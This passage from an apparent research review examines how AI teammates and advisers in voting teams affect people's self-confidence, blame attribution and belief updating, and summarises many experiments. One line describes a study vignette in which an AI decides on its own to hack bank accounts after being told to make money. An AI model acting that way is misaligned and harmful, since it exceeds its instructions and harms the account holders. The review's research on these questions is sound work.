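Hu and colleagues' clearest result is that even one low-performing AI could make a team perform significantly worse, partly because a bad proposal needs only two votes to win. For the student, this means more team failures that are weak evidence of her own ability.

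People may also find it harder to learn about a pair of AIs when one is good and one is bad than when both are bad. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan in which designers worked with more than one AI. Feedback about one AI affected how people saw the other, and confidence could decline over time even when an AI performed well. The designers received suggestions but were not outvoted. The problem could be worse in a voting team, because the screen shows the majority's decision. If Alex and Taylor both vote for a harmful change, the student has to remember who proposed it to know whether one of them suggested it or only supported it.

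### How far the results reach

All the participants were engineering undergraduates working on bridges. They had enough training to form their own view of a proposal, but most were presumably not experts. An experienced engineer might lose less confidence after a lost vote, or judge better whether the winning proposal deserved to win. Thirty rounds, each with a new problem, is also a short time to learn about two teammates. The students' expectations of AI may also be out of date, since people who now use much more capable AI every day could start with more confidence in Alex and Taylor and so take a lost vote more seriously.

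No replication appears to have been published. Kargarnovin and colleagues searched for studies published up to August 2025, and when they discuss voting, Hu and colleagues' experiment is the only one they cite. More recent experiments resemble parts of it:

- UNIST's *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) describes a study in which people discussed questions with several AIs and reported their opinions and confidence five times. On informative tasks, a united AI majority changed opinions fastest. A persistent minority had less influence at first, but sometimes produced slower and deeper changes. The majority could persuade people, but it did not settle a decision for them.
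- In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AIs, and switched answers more readily when the AIs agreed. The people kept the final say.
- Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide points in groups of three under majority rule. The screen identified each opponent as human or AI, although people made every decision. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round, and other players included them in fewer agreements. The researchers were studying who gained from the bargaining, not how it affected anyone's self-confidence.

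Repeated ratings like those in the UNIST study could show whether losing a vote has a lasting effect. Godazgar and colleagues' method could supply the missing human comparison. Researchers could give every student the same proposals, votes and results, but tell half of them that Alex and Taylor are people. Any difference in emotion or self-confidence between the groups would then come from what the students believed about their teammates.

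## Do people blame themselves or the AI when a joint decision fails?

A team decision can fail for several reasons, including the person's judgement, the AI's judgement and chance. Psychologists use "attribution" to mean how people divide a result among its causes. A failure should lower a person's self-confidence only to the extent that she attributes it to her own ability, so two people can draw different conclusions about themselves from the same failure.

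The evidence is mixed. In studies of AI advice, people lost self-confidence when the AI performed badly. In studies without AI, people more often took credit for success and blamed failure on luck. None of these experiments gave an AI a vote, so applying them to a team like Dana's takes some inference.

### From blame to self-confidence

Suppose Dana now works only with Alpha, which gives her advice that she can accept or reject. She wants to thicken a diagonal, Alpha suggests an extra bar, she takes the suggestion, and the bridge gets worse. She learns little about her own proposal, but she did accept bad advice, so she might reasonably become a little less confident in her ability to judge Alpha's suggestions. If she is then asked only how good she is at designing trusses, she can record that doubt only in her rating of that separate skill.

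Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, tested how much attribution affects what people learn about themselves. They asked 64 students to estimate quantities such as the heights of houses and the weights of animals, and after each estimate gave them a fictitious score comparing them with other students. For some types of question, the researchers warned that the computer might have altered the score, and asked after each score whether the student thought it had. Students changed their expectations of their own performance less when they thought the computer had altered the score. The experiment involved no AI adviser or joint decisions.

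Mayer and colleagues described these changes with a standard learning rule. A simplified version is:

new self-confidence = old self-confidence + α × share × (result − old self-confidence)

The learning rate α sets how strongly a person reacts to results in general, and "share" is the fraction of the result that Dana attributes to herself, from 0 to 1. If she blames a failure entirely on Alpha, her share is 0 and her self-confidence does not change. The researchers' own models also have separate learning rates for good and bad news, and give extreme scores less weight.

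### The cycle of self-blame and reliance

Much of the concern about self-blame goes back to two advice experiments by Leah Chong and her colleagues, one with chess puzzles and one with trusses. The chess study, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), combined an experiment with a quantitative model of how good and bad experiences change people's confidence in themselves and in the AI. Poor AI performance lowered people's self-confidence, and self-confidence, not confidence in the AI, drove their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The researchers conclude that people often wrongly blamed themselves and entered a "vicious cycle" of relying on a poor AI.

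This invented example shows how such a cycle could work, using the simplified rule above rather than Chong and colleagues' model. Dana's own proposals help the bridge 60% of the time, and Alpha's help 20% of the time. Dana starts with an accurate self-confidence of 60%, and her learning rate is 0.2. A helpful change counts as 100% and a harmful one as 0%. She always takes full credit or blame for her own proposals. The last three columns show her self-confidence if she takes all, half or none of the blame for Alpha's proposals.

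| Round | Proposal used | Result | All the blame | Half the blame | No blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | Alpha's | Harmed | 48% | 54% | 60% |
| 2 | Alpha's | Harmed | 38% | 49% | 60% |
| 3 | Dana's | Helped | 51% | 59% | 68% |
| 4 | Alpha's | Harmed | 41% | 53% | 68% |

Only one of Dana's proposals was tried, and it succeeded, yet her self-confidence ends up at 41% if she takes all the blame. Lower self-confidence makes her more likely to follow Alpha in the next round, which leads to more failures she can blame on herself. Trying her own proposals would correct her view of herself, but she tries them less and less.

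The long-run effect can be large. If Dana's chance of following Alpha is 100% minus her self-confidence, and she attributes every result entirely to herself, her self-confidence will settle at around 33%. She will then follow Alpha in two-thirds of rounds, and only a third of the changes will help the bridge, compared with 60% if she ignored Alpha. Her 33% estimate will be accurate for the pair's success rate, but she will have mistaken it for her own ability.

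### What happened in the truss study

The truss experiment supports part of this account. Chong and colleagues gave 100 engineering students 30 problems each. After problem 20, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% for half the students and rose from 20% to 80% for the other half. Over the first 20 problems, students with lower self-confidence relied more on the weak AI, as the cycle predicts, but self-confidence had no clear relationship with reliance on the good AI.

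However, the students who relied most on the weak AI already tended to rate themselves lower before the first problem, so the AI's failures can't have caused those lower ratings. These students were not noticeably worse designers, as the correlation between unaided scores and reliance on the weak AI was −0.04. Low self-confidence was therefore a poor reason to follow the weak AI, whose suggestions were worse on average than the students' own choices.

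The results after problem 20 are harder to explain. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, the AI's accuracy did not affect students' self-confidence at first, but their self-confidence fell when that accuracy changed, whether the AI got better or worse. If students had simply taken the blame for failures and the credit for successes, those whose AI improved should have become more confident.

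The two groups may have lost confidence for different reasons. Students whose AI got worse saw more failures and could have blamed themselves, while students whose AI got better might have felt less able by comparison. However, average self-confidence was already drifting down in both groups before the switch, and the experiment had no group whose AI stayed the same, so it is hard to tell how much of the later fall the switch caused.

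Students in the truss study seem to have blamed the AI as well as themselves. Their confidence in it changed when it performed poorly, but not when it performed well. Their confidence in the AI and their confidence in themselves also had opposite effects on whether they accepted its suggestions, whereas in the chess study only self-confidence had an effect. If a failure also lowers people's confidence in the AI, and they act on that, they have a reason to stop following it even as they come to doubt themselves. The truss result suggests that this sometimes slows the cycle, although it would not have done so in the chess study.

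People can misplace credit in the same way. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research in which people who relied on generative AI for logic problems became overconfident in their own performance. In the paper's own experiment, though, people who saw AI advice became more confident in the AI, so they gave it at least some of the credit. People became more confident in themselves after declining advice, perhaps because they found they could manage without it.

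### Claiming skill and blaming luck

The self-blame in the chess study is surprising, because people usually judge their own part in a result generously, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias. The bias also appears when two people share a result. In the human part of *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs played a game and then divided the credit for a success or the blame for a failure. They claimed more credit than blame, although the average difference was small (0.081).

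In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied the bias in a game that involved no AI and was designed to make skill and luck hard to tell apart. Players tried to hit the centre of a cartoon mole on a touchscreen, then saw a good or bad result. The result depended on their aim in some stretches of play and was random in others. The game switched between the two about every 29 attempts, and players were not told when. After each attempt, they judged whether the result reflected skill or chance and rated how sure they were.

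The 51 players in the main analysis chose "skill" more often after a good result than after a bad one. A small difference was justified, because 56% of results were good in the skill stretches, compared with 50% in the others. If the two kinds of stretch were equally common, a player with no idea where her finger had landed should have put the chance of skill at about 53% after a good result and 47% after a bad one. But the players' choices differed by more than the evidence warranted. When their aim did decide the result, they were worse at recognising this after a failure than after a success.

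To find out why, Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model in which a player compares each result with the one she expected. A mismatch, such as a bad result after what felt like a good hit, counts as evidence that the game is random, and older evidence gradually counts for less. The model fitted best when the researchers assumed that players overestimated their aim, as if a good hit could land almost twice as far from the centre as it really could. They also had to let two settings differ between good and bad results, but removing the overestimate worsened the fit more than removing either difference. The researchers acknowledge that players may partly have misjudged the game's difficulty rather than their own aim.

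Blaming luck can therefore follow logically from overestimating one's ability. A player who wrongly believes she hit the mole in the middle has good reason to suspect the game when it shows a bad result.

The study's ratings measured players' confidence in their decisions about what caused a result, not their self-confidence. After bad results, players were more confident when the results were random than when they depended on skill, but there was no such difference after good results. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that players were overconfident when blaming failures on chance, but not when crediting successes to themselves.

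People in Chong and colleagues' studies do not seem to have protected their self-confidence by blaming the AI, although these results suggest they might have, since an AI teammate is another outside cause to blame. One possible reason is that people start with different views of their own ability. Okamoto and colleagues' players overestimated their aim, so failures surprised them. The truss students began slightly below the neutral point on the self-confidence scale, so a failed bridge may have seemed to confirm that they were not very good at the task.

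Zamfir and Dayan (2022), in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, provide some support for this explanation from a game of skill without AI. People's beliefs about their skill affected how they explained results, and these explanations affected their beliefs in turn. As people's estimates of their skill rose, they took more credit for wins and less blame for losses. Mayer and colleagues found a weaker self-serving tendency in people with lower self-esteem. A less confident person could therefore lose more confidence than a confident one after seeing the same AI failures. No one appears to have tested this with AI teammates.

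### When the AI gets the blame

How clearly people can see the AI's mistake probably affects whom they blame. In *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), a preliminary study of advice, participants felt less self-blame when a wrong suggestion came from a computer than when it came from another person. They knew the suggestion's source and that it was wrong. The researchers found no significant differences in the other negative emotions they measured and call for further studies to confirm the result.

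People may react differently when they can't tell who made the mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with nothing to indicate which member had caused it. When participants imagined themselves on the team, they accepted 7 to 10 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, if their teammate was an AI rather than a person. The researchers suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, so they hold the human responsible for questioning or overriding it.

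This is limited evidence about self-confidence because the participants imagined the mistake and judged moral responsibility, not skill. A loan officer can accept responsibility for failing to check an AI's work without concluding that she is bad at assessing loans. Still, the two studies together suggest that people blame themselves less when they can see that the AI was wrong, although neither study varied how visible the AI's error was. If so, showing a voting team how each member's proposal would have performed could reduce misplaced self-blame.

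A person's own part in the choice should matter too. In the game played by human pairs, people who had taken more risk than their partner accepted more of the blame for a failure, and more cautious players deflected it. Observers make similar distinctions when an AI is involved:

- Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that observers blamed a person more for an AI's mistake if the person could in theory have taken control, even when there was no time to do so.
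- In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to hack bank accounts. Observers put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI.

If people judge themselves as these observers judged others, they should blame themselves more after following bad advice, which they could have rejected, than after losing a vote. Dana argued for a different change and could not stop Alpha and Beta from making theirs. She would have had less of an excuse if she had voted for the extra bar herself. Lower self-blame after losing a vote would fit the reported rise in self-confidence after weak AIs outvoted people in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence for that rise is thin.

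### Several AIs and late results

When two AIs give advice, a person who blames the AI still has to work out which one. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this using a naval strategy game, again with AI advice and no votes. They analysed data from 26 people who played six games each. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, the player divided a small fleet of aircraft between attacking the enemy's carrier and defending their own. One AI recommended how many aircraft to send on the attack, and the other recommended how many to use in defence. The final score appeared at the end of the game.

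Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders out late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players often left their defence largely unchanged and instead delayed their attack, which affected the score less and went against the attack adviser's recommendations to attack early. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players tended to blame one of the AIs for a failure and struggled to tell whose advice they should have overridden.

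The players' moves are only indirect evidence of blame. Someone who has just lost badly might hold aircraft back out of caution, without blaming the attack adviser. Players did become more defensive after heavy losses, which fits that explanation. Parakh and Feigh also cite earlier research in which people tended to share responsibility for good outcomes but blame a single party for bad ones, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI.

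The experiment also doesn't show what effect the delay had, because every player faced the same delay. A score at the end of seven linked decisions plausibly makes it hard to identify the bad one, but the screen also showed a running score, so players had some idea of how they were doing before the end. And because everyone had two advisers, the experiment can't separate the effect of having several AIs from the general difficulty of the game. After each game, the researchers asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had made a completely incorrect suggestion. They have not yet analysed those answers, which would be a more direct guide to whom the players blamed.

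## Does good news change confidence more than bad news, and does the wording matter?

People who take credit for successes and blame failures on luck should gain more self-confidence from good news than they lose from equally strong bad news. But the experimental results are mixed. Some experiments found that good news changed confidence more, some found that bad news did, and others found no difference.

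None of the experiments below gave an AI a vote, and most did not involve AI. Those that did examined people's confidence in the AI, when they asked it for feedback, or how they responded to criticism that an AI had softened.

### How much weight people give each kind of news

In the IQ experiment by Mobius and colleagues, good and bad messages were equally informative. By Bayes' rule, a good one should have multiplied a student's odds of being in the top half by 3, and a bad one should have divided them by 3. To measure how far students departed from this, the researchers gave each kind of message its own weight:

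After a good message: new log-odds = δ × old log-odds + β(good) × ln 3

After a bad message: new log-odds = δ × old log-odds − β(bad) × ln 3

Here δ is the weight a student gives to what she believed before. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, all three weights are 1. The students' δ was close to 1, but their weight was only 0.37 on good news and 0.30 on bad news, so a good message multiplied their odds by about 1.5 and a bad one divided them by about 1.4.

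For example, a student who is 70% sure of being in the top half has odds of 2.33 to 1. A good message raises her odds to 3.50 to 1, or 78%. The table compares her with someone who follows Bayes' rule, taking δ as exactly 1.

| Messages received | Bayes' rule | Students' weights |
|---|---|---|
| One good | 87.5% | 78% |
| One bad | 44% | 63% |
| One good and one bad | 70% | 71.5% |
| Two good and two bad | 70% | 73% |

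Her confidence rises 8 points after good news and falls 7 after bad. Under Bayes' rule, the fall should be much larger than the rise here, so these nearly equal changes show a bias towards good news. The bias is easier to see in the 224 students who happened to receive two good and two bad messages. The messages cancelled out, yet the students' confidence rose by an average of 4.8 points.

Underreaction to both kinds of news delays learning more than the asymmetry does. With these weights, a student in the top half would move their log-odds towards the truth at about 40% of the speed that Bayes' rule prescribes. For a student in the bottom half, who gets bad news three times out of four, the figure is about 27%. If students gave both kinds of news the average of the two weights, both figures would be about 34%. The asymmetry therefore adds to the delay for the students who most need to lower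 their estimates.

The estimates leave out students who ever changed their belief in the wrong direction and those who never changed it. With these students included, the weights drop to 0.26 for good news and 0.21 for bad news, so good news still counts for more. High scorers on the IQ test were as biased as low scorers, so poor reasoning is an unlikely explanation.

A wish to protect one's self-image is a more plausible explanation, but it is better supported for the underreaction than for the asymmetry. When students judged the robot instead of themselves, the weight they gave good news rose from 0.43 to 0.79, and the weight they gave bad news rose from 0.33 to 0.69. They clearly reacted more to news about the robot. The asymmetry also shrank relative to the overall reaction, but the change was not statistically significant. This follow-up had only 78 students, and the strictest comparison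 used 160 of their judgements.

### Other experiments disagree

If self-image causes the asymmetry, it should disappear when only money is at stake. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, tested this without AI. Participants judged which of two states was true. They knew the starting odds, which ranged from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6, and then saw a series of coloured balls that gave partial evidence of which state it was. Some participants would earn a larger bonus in one state, so for them a ball that pointed to that state was good news.

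These participants reacted about equally to good and bad news. In one version of the bonus, the weights were 1.02 for good news and 1.12 for bad news. In another, they were 1.14 and 1.11. None of the four differed significantly from 1. Most people's own weights for good and bad news were also close together, so the averages were not the result of equally large groups of optimists and pessimists cancelling out.

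This fits the self-image explanation, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Barron's participants knew the exact starting odds, while the students in Mobius and colleagues' experiment had to start from their own estimate of how well they had done. People may find it easier to interpret evidence as they like when their initial beliefs are vague.

Experiments on self-image have also produced mixed results. Barron counts three economics papers in which people gave more weight to good news, three in which they gave more weight to bad news, and five, including Barron's own, that found no asymmetry. One of the first three found the asymmetry in people's beliefs about their beauty but not their IQ. Barron considers several possible explanations for the disagreement, such as participants' initial knowledge and the form of the signals, but none fully accounts for it. Psychologists have come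 closer to agreeing that people give more weight to good news, although critics dispute their methods.

Experimenters studying a voting team therefore can't assume that people learn more from being proved right than from being proved wrong. They have to estimate the direction and size of any asymmetry from that team's own data.

### A month later

Good and bad news may differ more in how long their effects last. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2019), a study that didn't involve AI, participants took a short intelligence test, were placed in groups of ten, and estimated how likely they were to rank in the upper half. They then learned whether they had beaten three randomly chosen members of their group. Because the three were chosen at random, two people with the same rank could receive different news, so differences in ability can't explain the results. Some participants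 gave a second estimate in the same session, and others gave it a month later.

| Time of second estimate | Rise after good news | Fall after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | 10.8 points | 14.2 points |
| One month later | 11.1 points | 3.8 points |

In the short run, bad news seems to have changed confidence more than good news did. Participants began overconfident on average, so bad news should have moved them further, and the difference disappeared once Zimmermann adjusted for the changes Bayes' rule predicted. After a month, the effect of good news was intact, but most of the effect of bad news had gone. Average confidence did not change over the month in a group that received no news, so a general upward drift does not explain this result.

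Memory seems to be part of the reason. In a separate group, all but one participant could repeat their results about 20 minutes after seeing them. A month later, 91% of those who got good news remembered it correctly, compared with 50% of those who got bad news. People who got bad news also tended to remember winning more comparisons than they had.

Participants had not lost the memory altogether, since more of them recalled the bad news correctly when Zimmermann paid them more for a right answer. The effect of bad news also lasted longer when participants knew in advance that they would estimate their rank again for money a month later. This makes it hard to predict what would happen in a voting team. An engineer who must rate her own judgement every week has a reason to remember her failures, while one who moves to another project may not. Hu and colleagues could not have detected this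 kind of change in their 30-round experiment without contacting the students again later.

### How single results add up to self-confidence

A voting team produces a long series of results, each of which gives a little evidence of a person's ability. Rouault and colleagues propose that people build self-confidence from outcomes when they can see them, and from their confidence in each decision when they can't. This would explain how participants in their dot-judging experiments, which did not involve AI, could tell easy tasks from hard ones without feedback.

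Decision confidence was a limited substitute for feedback, however. A second experiment, with 29 new participants, varied practice from 2 to 10 attempts per task. With more attempts, participants became better at identifying their stronger task, but only when they saw whether each answer was right. If the same is true of voting, a team member who never learns how decisions turned out may know little more about her own ability after many rounds than after a few.

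Unrepresentative feedback also has a large effect on people's estimates of their overall performance. In both of Katyal and colleagues' experiments with the rigged auditor, these estimates differed by 1.77 standard deviations between blocks with mostly positive and mostly negative checks. Participants' confidence in individual decisions was the same in both kinds of block in the first experiment and only slightly higher with mostly positive checks in the second. People can therefore become much less sure of their ability while staying about as sure of each answer.

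Some of the effect lasted after the auditor had gone. Participants started the next block slightly more confident in their answers if the feedback in the previous one had been mostly positive, even when they had moved from judging amounts of fruit to a memory task. The carry-over was small, but it suggests that a run of lost votes on one type of problem could affect how a person approaches another.

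Katyal and colleagues also asked about symptoms of anxiety and depression in these general-population samples. People with more symptoms had lower confidence both in single answers and in their overall performance. They responded to the auditor's checks, including negative feedback, much as other people did, but feeling sure of an answer raised their view of their overall performance less. If this holds in a voting team, anxious members could lose the most confidence when nobody shows them the results, because they would have to rely on their own sense of having answered correctly, which they tend to discount.

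Low self-esteem seems to have a partly similar effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Perceptual metacognition and self-esteem*, 2025) used a questionnaire to select students with high and low self-esteem, then gave them a similar dot-judging task. The two groups were equally accurate, but in one experiment, with 62 students, those with low self-esteem rated both their individual answers and their overall performance lower.

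In another experiment, 72 students completed sessions with positive, neutral and negative feedback. Their accuracy did not change significantly. Their overall ratings of their own performance, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 4 points below their accuracy with positive feedback, 13 with neutral feedback and 25 with negative feedback. Compared with neutral feedback, positive feedback therefore narrowed the gap by 9 points and negative feedback widened it by 12, with no sign that positive feedback had the larger effect. Feedback affected these overall ratings similarly in students with high and low self-esteem. Only students with low self-esteem became more confident in individual answers with positive feedback and less confident with negative feedback.

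The gaps between ratings and accuracy need careful interpretation because students rated their performance from "terrible" to "excellent", and someone who is right 80% of the time would not necessarily choose 8 out of 10. The differences between the three kinds of feedback are more trustworthy because everyone used the same scale throughout.

Together with Katyal and colleagues' results, this gives little support to the idea that vulnerable people's self-confidence is especially sensitive to bad feedback. People with low self-esteem or more symptoms of anxiety and depression start with lower confidence, but feedback shifts their overall view of their performance about as much as it shifts everyone else's.

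### When the news is about the AI

Dana can learn about both herself and Alpha from the same result. Two experiments show how people's confidence in an AI, rather than in themselves, changes as they see it succeed or fail.

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched moving coloured dots and saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common, with its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right, then found out whether it was. The colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. The AI's stated confidence was too high for one group and too low for another.

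The researchers fitted a learning model to these judgements. Part of it describes "baseline trust", a person's tendency to believe the AI whatever confidence it states:

new baseline trust = old baseline trust + α × (result − expectation)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the expectation is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI would be right. The learning rate α can differ between successes and failures. With the overconfident AI, α averaged 0.29 after the AI was right and 0.46 after it was wrong.

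If a participant in this group thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being right, a success raises baseline trust by 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.06, on a log-odds scale. A failure lowers it by 0.46 × 0.8, or about 0.37, which is about six times as much. Most of that difference comes from the failure being four times as surprising. The higher learning rate for failures accounts for the rest.

With the underconfident AI, the learning rates reversed to 0.51 after a success and 0.14 after a failure. People evidently have no fixed tendency to learn more from an AI's failures or from its successes. Li and Steyvers conclude that participants learned most from the results that best revealed how the AI's stated confidence was off. Participants never gave an answer of their own, so their self-image was not at stake as it is for someone who has just lost a vote.

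Many people don't visibly react to single results. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose whether to use the AI, learned whether it was right, and estimated how likely it was to be right in future on a scale from 0 to 100. In 67.3% of rounds, their estimate changed by less than one point.

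On average, estimates moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implied (a slope of 0.49). This could mean that everyone moved half as far as they should have, or that some people moved fully while others didn't move. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at estimates that changed, the slope rose to 0.95. That figure overstates how well people updated, because it leaves out the rounds in which they should have moved and didn't, but it shows that the overall average poorly describes what most people did in any one round.

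The participants who never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy saw results as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the others. They may have been stubborn, tired of answering the same question, or unwilling to move a slider for a small change of mind. Participants were slightly more likely to change their estimate after the AI failed than after it succeeded, even when the two results were equally surprising.

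The same pattern could explain some of the underreaction in the IQ experiment, where about 36% of students repeated their previous estimate after each message. But it can't explain the asymmetry, because good news still had more weight than bad news when Mobius and colleagues dropped all the unchanged estimates.

### Choosing which results to examine

Outside experiments, people can often decide how closely to look at their failures. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied this with data from 52,000 players on an online chess site, where players can ask a very strong chess AI to assess every move after a game. In games against computer opponents, players requested this feedback after about 21% of wins but only 11% of losses. More skilled players were more willing to examine their losses.

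This feedback is about the player's own moves, but Riedl and Bogert did not measure confidence. The effect on confidence could be considerable if people judge themselves by the games they review. Players won 43% of the games in the data, but at the rates above, wins would make up about 59% of the games they reviewed. Players know when they have lost, though, so if they skip the review, they miss only the details of what they did wrong.

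The reason for the gap is less clear. Players might avoid bad news, or they might lose and skip the review for the same reason, such as being tired or making little effort. Riedl and Bogert report that after they adjusted for signs of motivation, such as how recently a person had played, players were more likely to seek feedback after a loss. That reversal looks fragile because the adjusted effect was small, had a wide margin of error, and turned slightly negative in another version of the model. Still, motivation may account for much of the gap.

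Mobius and colleagues found more direct evidence that some people avoid news about themselves. About 10% of their students were willing to pay not to learn for certain whether they had scored in the top half, and this was more common among less confident students. If a voting system lets people choose whether to see how their own proposal would have done, some of the least confident members might therefore miss the information they need to correct their view of themselves.

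### Changing the words

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to describe the same result in different ways without changing what people can learn from it. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with positive and negative feedback nearly did this. Students saw a message after every five answers. If they got more than half right but not all, the positive version read "Mostly correct! Your performance has exceeded our expectations!" and the negative version read "There are still errors! Your performance did not meet our expectations!" The neutral version gave only the range in which their accuracy fell.

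The 21-point difference between positive and negative sessions is large, but wording may not have caused all of it. Zhang and colleagues gave students easy practice questions before the positive sessions and hard ones before the negative sessions, and the practice alone could have made students feel more or less able. The messages also differed in content as well as tone. A student who reads that she has exceeded expectations may conclude that most people do worse, and she would be right to raise her estimate if she believed it.

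*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) varied the direction and wording of feedback separately. In the experiment, 137 people wrote a cover letter for a job and received a harsh critique of it three days later. The researchers randomly gave each person a high or low overall rating, which changed the direction of the feedback. For some participants, they also added an AI-written summary that restated the criticism more positively, leaving the original critique unchanged.

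People who received the summary accepted the criticism more readily, thought it fairer and felt more competent. Yang and colleagues had also predicted that the summary would protect people's belief in their writing ability, but they do not list this effect among their main findings. The summary's kinder wording did not significantly change how much work people put into revising their letters, whereas a low rating made them revise more.

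Neither experiment involved a team decision, where the wording problem is harder. Suppose Alpha and Beta outvote Dana, the team's choice succeeds, and the screen shows either "The team was right" or "You were wrong". If there were only two options, the messages would mean the same thing, so any difference in her self-confidence afterwards would come from the wording. In bridge design, "The team was right" could be true while "You were wrong" is misleading, because Dana's proposal might have done even better.

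The learning experiments without AI that found lower confidence when people were avoiding losses have a similar problem. They can't isolate the effect of wording, because the payoffs themselves differed. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell some participants that overruling them had gained the team 5 points, and others that their own choice would have left the team 5 points worse off. Researchers could also present the same verdict as coming from an AI or from a human judge. They would need to make clear that both sources were equally accurate, since people have good reason to learn less from a source they trust less.

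Such a test should ask participants both how capable they feel and how many of their last ten choices were right, because Yang and colleagues' results suggest that wording can affect people's feelings without changing their view of their ability. It should repeat both questions a month later. If people forget a blunt "You were wrong" sooner than a neutral report of the same result, the blunt version could lower their self-confidence more at first, yet they could learn less from it in the long run.

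## Do agreement among AIs and their stated confidence change how sure people are?

Dana sees Alpha's and Beta's votes before she sees how the bridge did, and many AI systems also state how sure they are of an answer. Both the votes and the stated confidence seem to change how sure people are. In the experiments below, people grew surer when several AIs agreed and often less sure when the AIs were almost evenly divided. Their confidence also moved towards the level an AI stated.

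None of these experiments gave every human and AI member an equal vote. Most studied advice or discussion. In the arrangement closest to a vote, a person and an AI each answered, and the more confident one's answer prevailed.

### Two reasons to follow a group

People may follow a group because it is probably right (informational influence) or to avoid standing out (normative influence). Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, which involved no AI, seems to have measured mostly normative influence. Participants did a visual task with an obvious answer after everyone else present had given the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer in about a third of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) puts the figure at 32%, and Tsuchiya and Baba put it at 37%.

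Whether someone who changes their vote also becomes less confident depends on why they changed it. If Dana votes for Alpha's proposal because she thinks Alpha and Beta are probably right, she should also feel less sure of her own. But if she only wants to avoid being the odd one out, she can change her vote and stay as sure of her proposal as before.

Neither reason obviously applies to AIs. Dana has little to fear from an AI's disapproval, and if Alpha and Beta run on the same model, the second vote may add almost no evidence. Their agreement is even weaker evidence if they saw each other's answers, because language models conform too. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes how models follow their peers' preferences and the risk that a wrong majority will mislead them.

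### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba tested the effect of agreement among AIs on 348 people. In their first study, 260 participants each made 50 predictions about income, reoffending or dating, with advice from one, three or five AIs.

The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about a case. The researchers chose trees that were each right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases but made different predictions on some of them, so agreement among the trees was some evidence that a prediction was right.

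Participants got 64% of cases right before any advice. On the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one AI and 68% with three. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and participants were not significantly more accurate with five AIs than with one on any task.

Larger panels of AIs didn't make people more confident overall. On the dating task, decision confidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, rose by 0.31 points after advice from one AI, 0.13 after three and 0.21 after five. Confidence depended much more on whether the panel agreed than on its size.

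### Unanimous and split panels

These results are for participants with three AIs. The middle columns cover cases where the person at first disagreed with the panel's majority.

| Task | Panel | Switched to the majority | Correct advice adopted | Correct own answers kept | Confidence before and after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 84% | 90% | 21% | 3.90, then 4.41 |
| Income | Split | 44% | 46% | 60% | 3.47, then 3.26 |
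| Reoffending | Unanimous | 56% | 54% | 42% | 3.66, then 4.06 |
| Reoffending | Split | 28% | 31% | 75% | 3.69, then 3.46 |
| Dating | Unanimous | 63% | 59% | 32% | 3.86, then 4.26 |
| Dating | Split | 35% | 37% | 65% | 3.58, then 3.36 |

On the income task, people switched almost twice as often when the panel was unanimous, and kept only about a fifth of their own correct answers. On every task, confidence rose after a unanimous panel and fell after a split one.

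The researchers did not assign unanimity at random, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves. AIs tend to agree on easy cases, and participants seem to have found the unanimous income cases easier too, since they were more confident about them before seeing any advice (3.90 against 3.47). The reoffending results are harder to explain this way, because confidence started at nearly the same level for unanimous and split cases, then rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice.

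Unanimity made people follow the AIs more, but it did not make them better at choosing when to follow. If people switched answers at random, the share of correct advice they adopted and the share of their own correct answers they kept would add up to 100%. With unanimous panels, the sums were 111% for income, 96% for reoffending and 91% for dating. With split panels, they were 106%, 106% and 102%. These are averages over participants, some of whom had few cases of each kind, so small differences mean little, but none of the sums is far from the 100% expected by chance.

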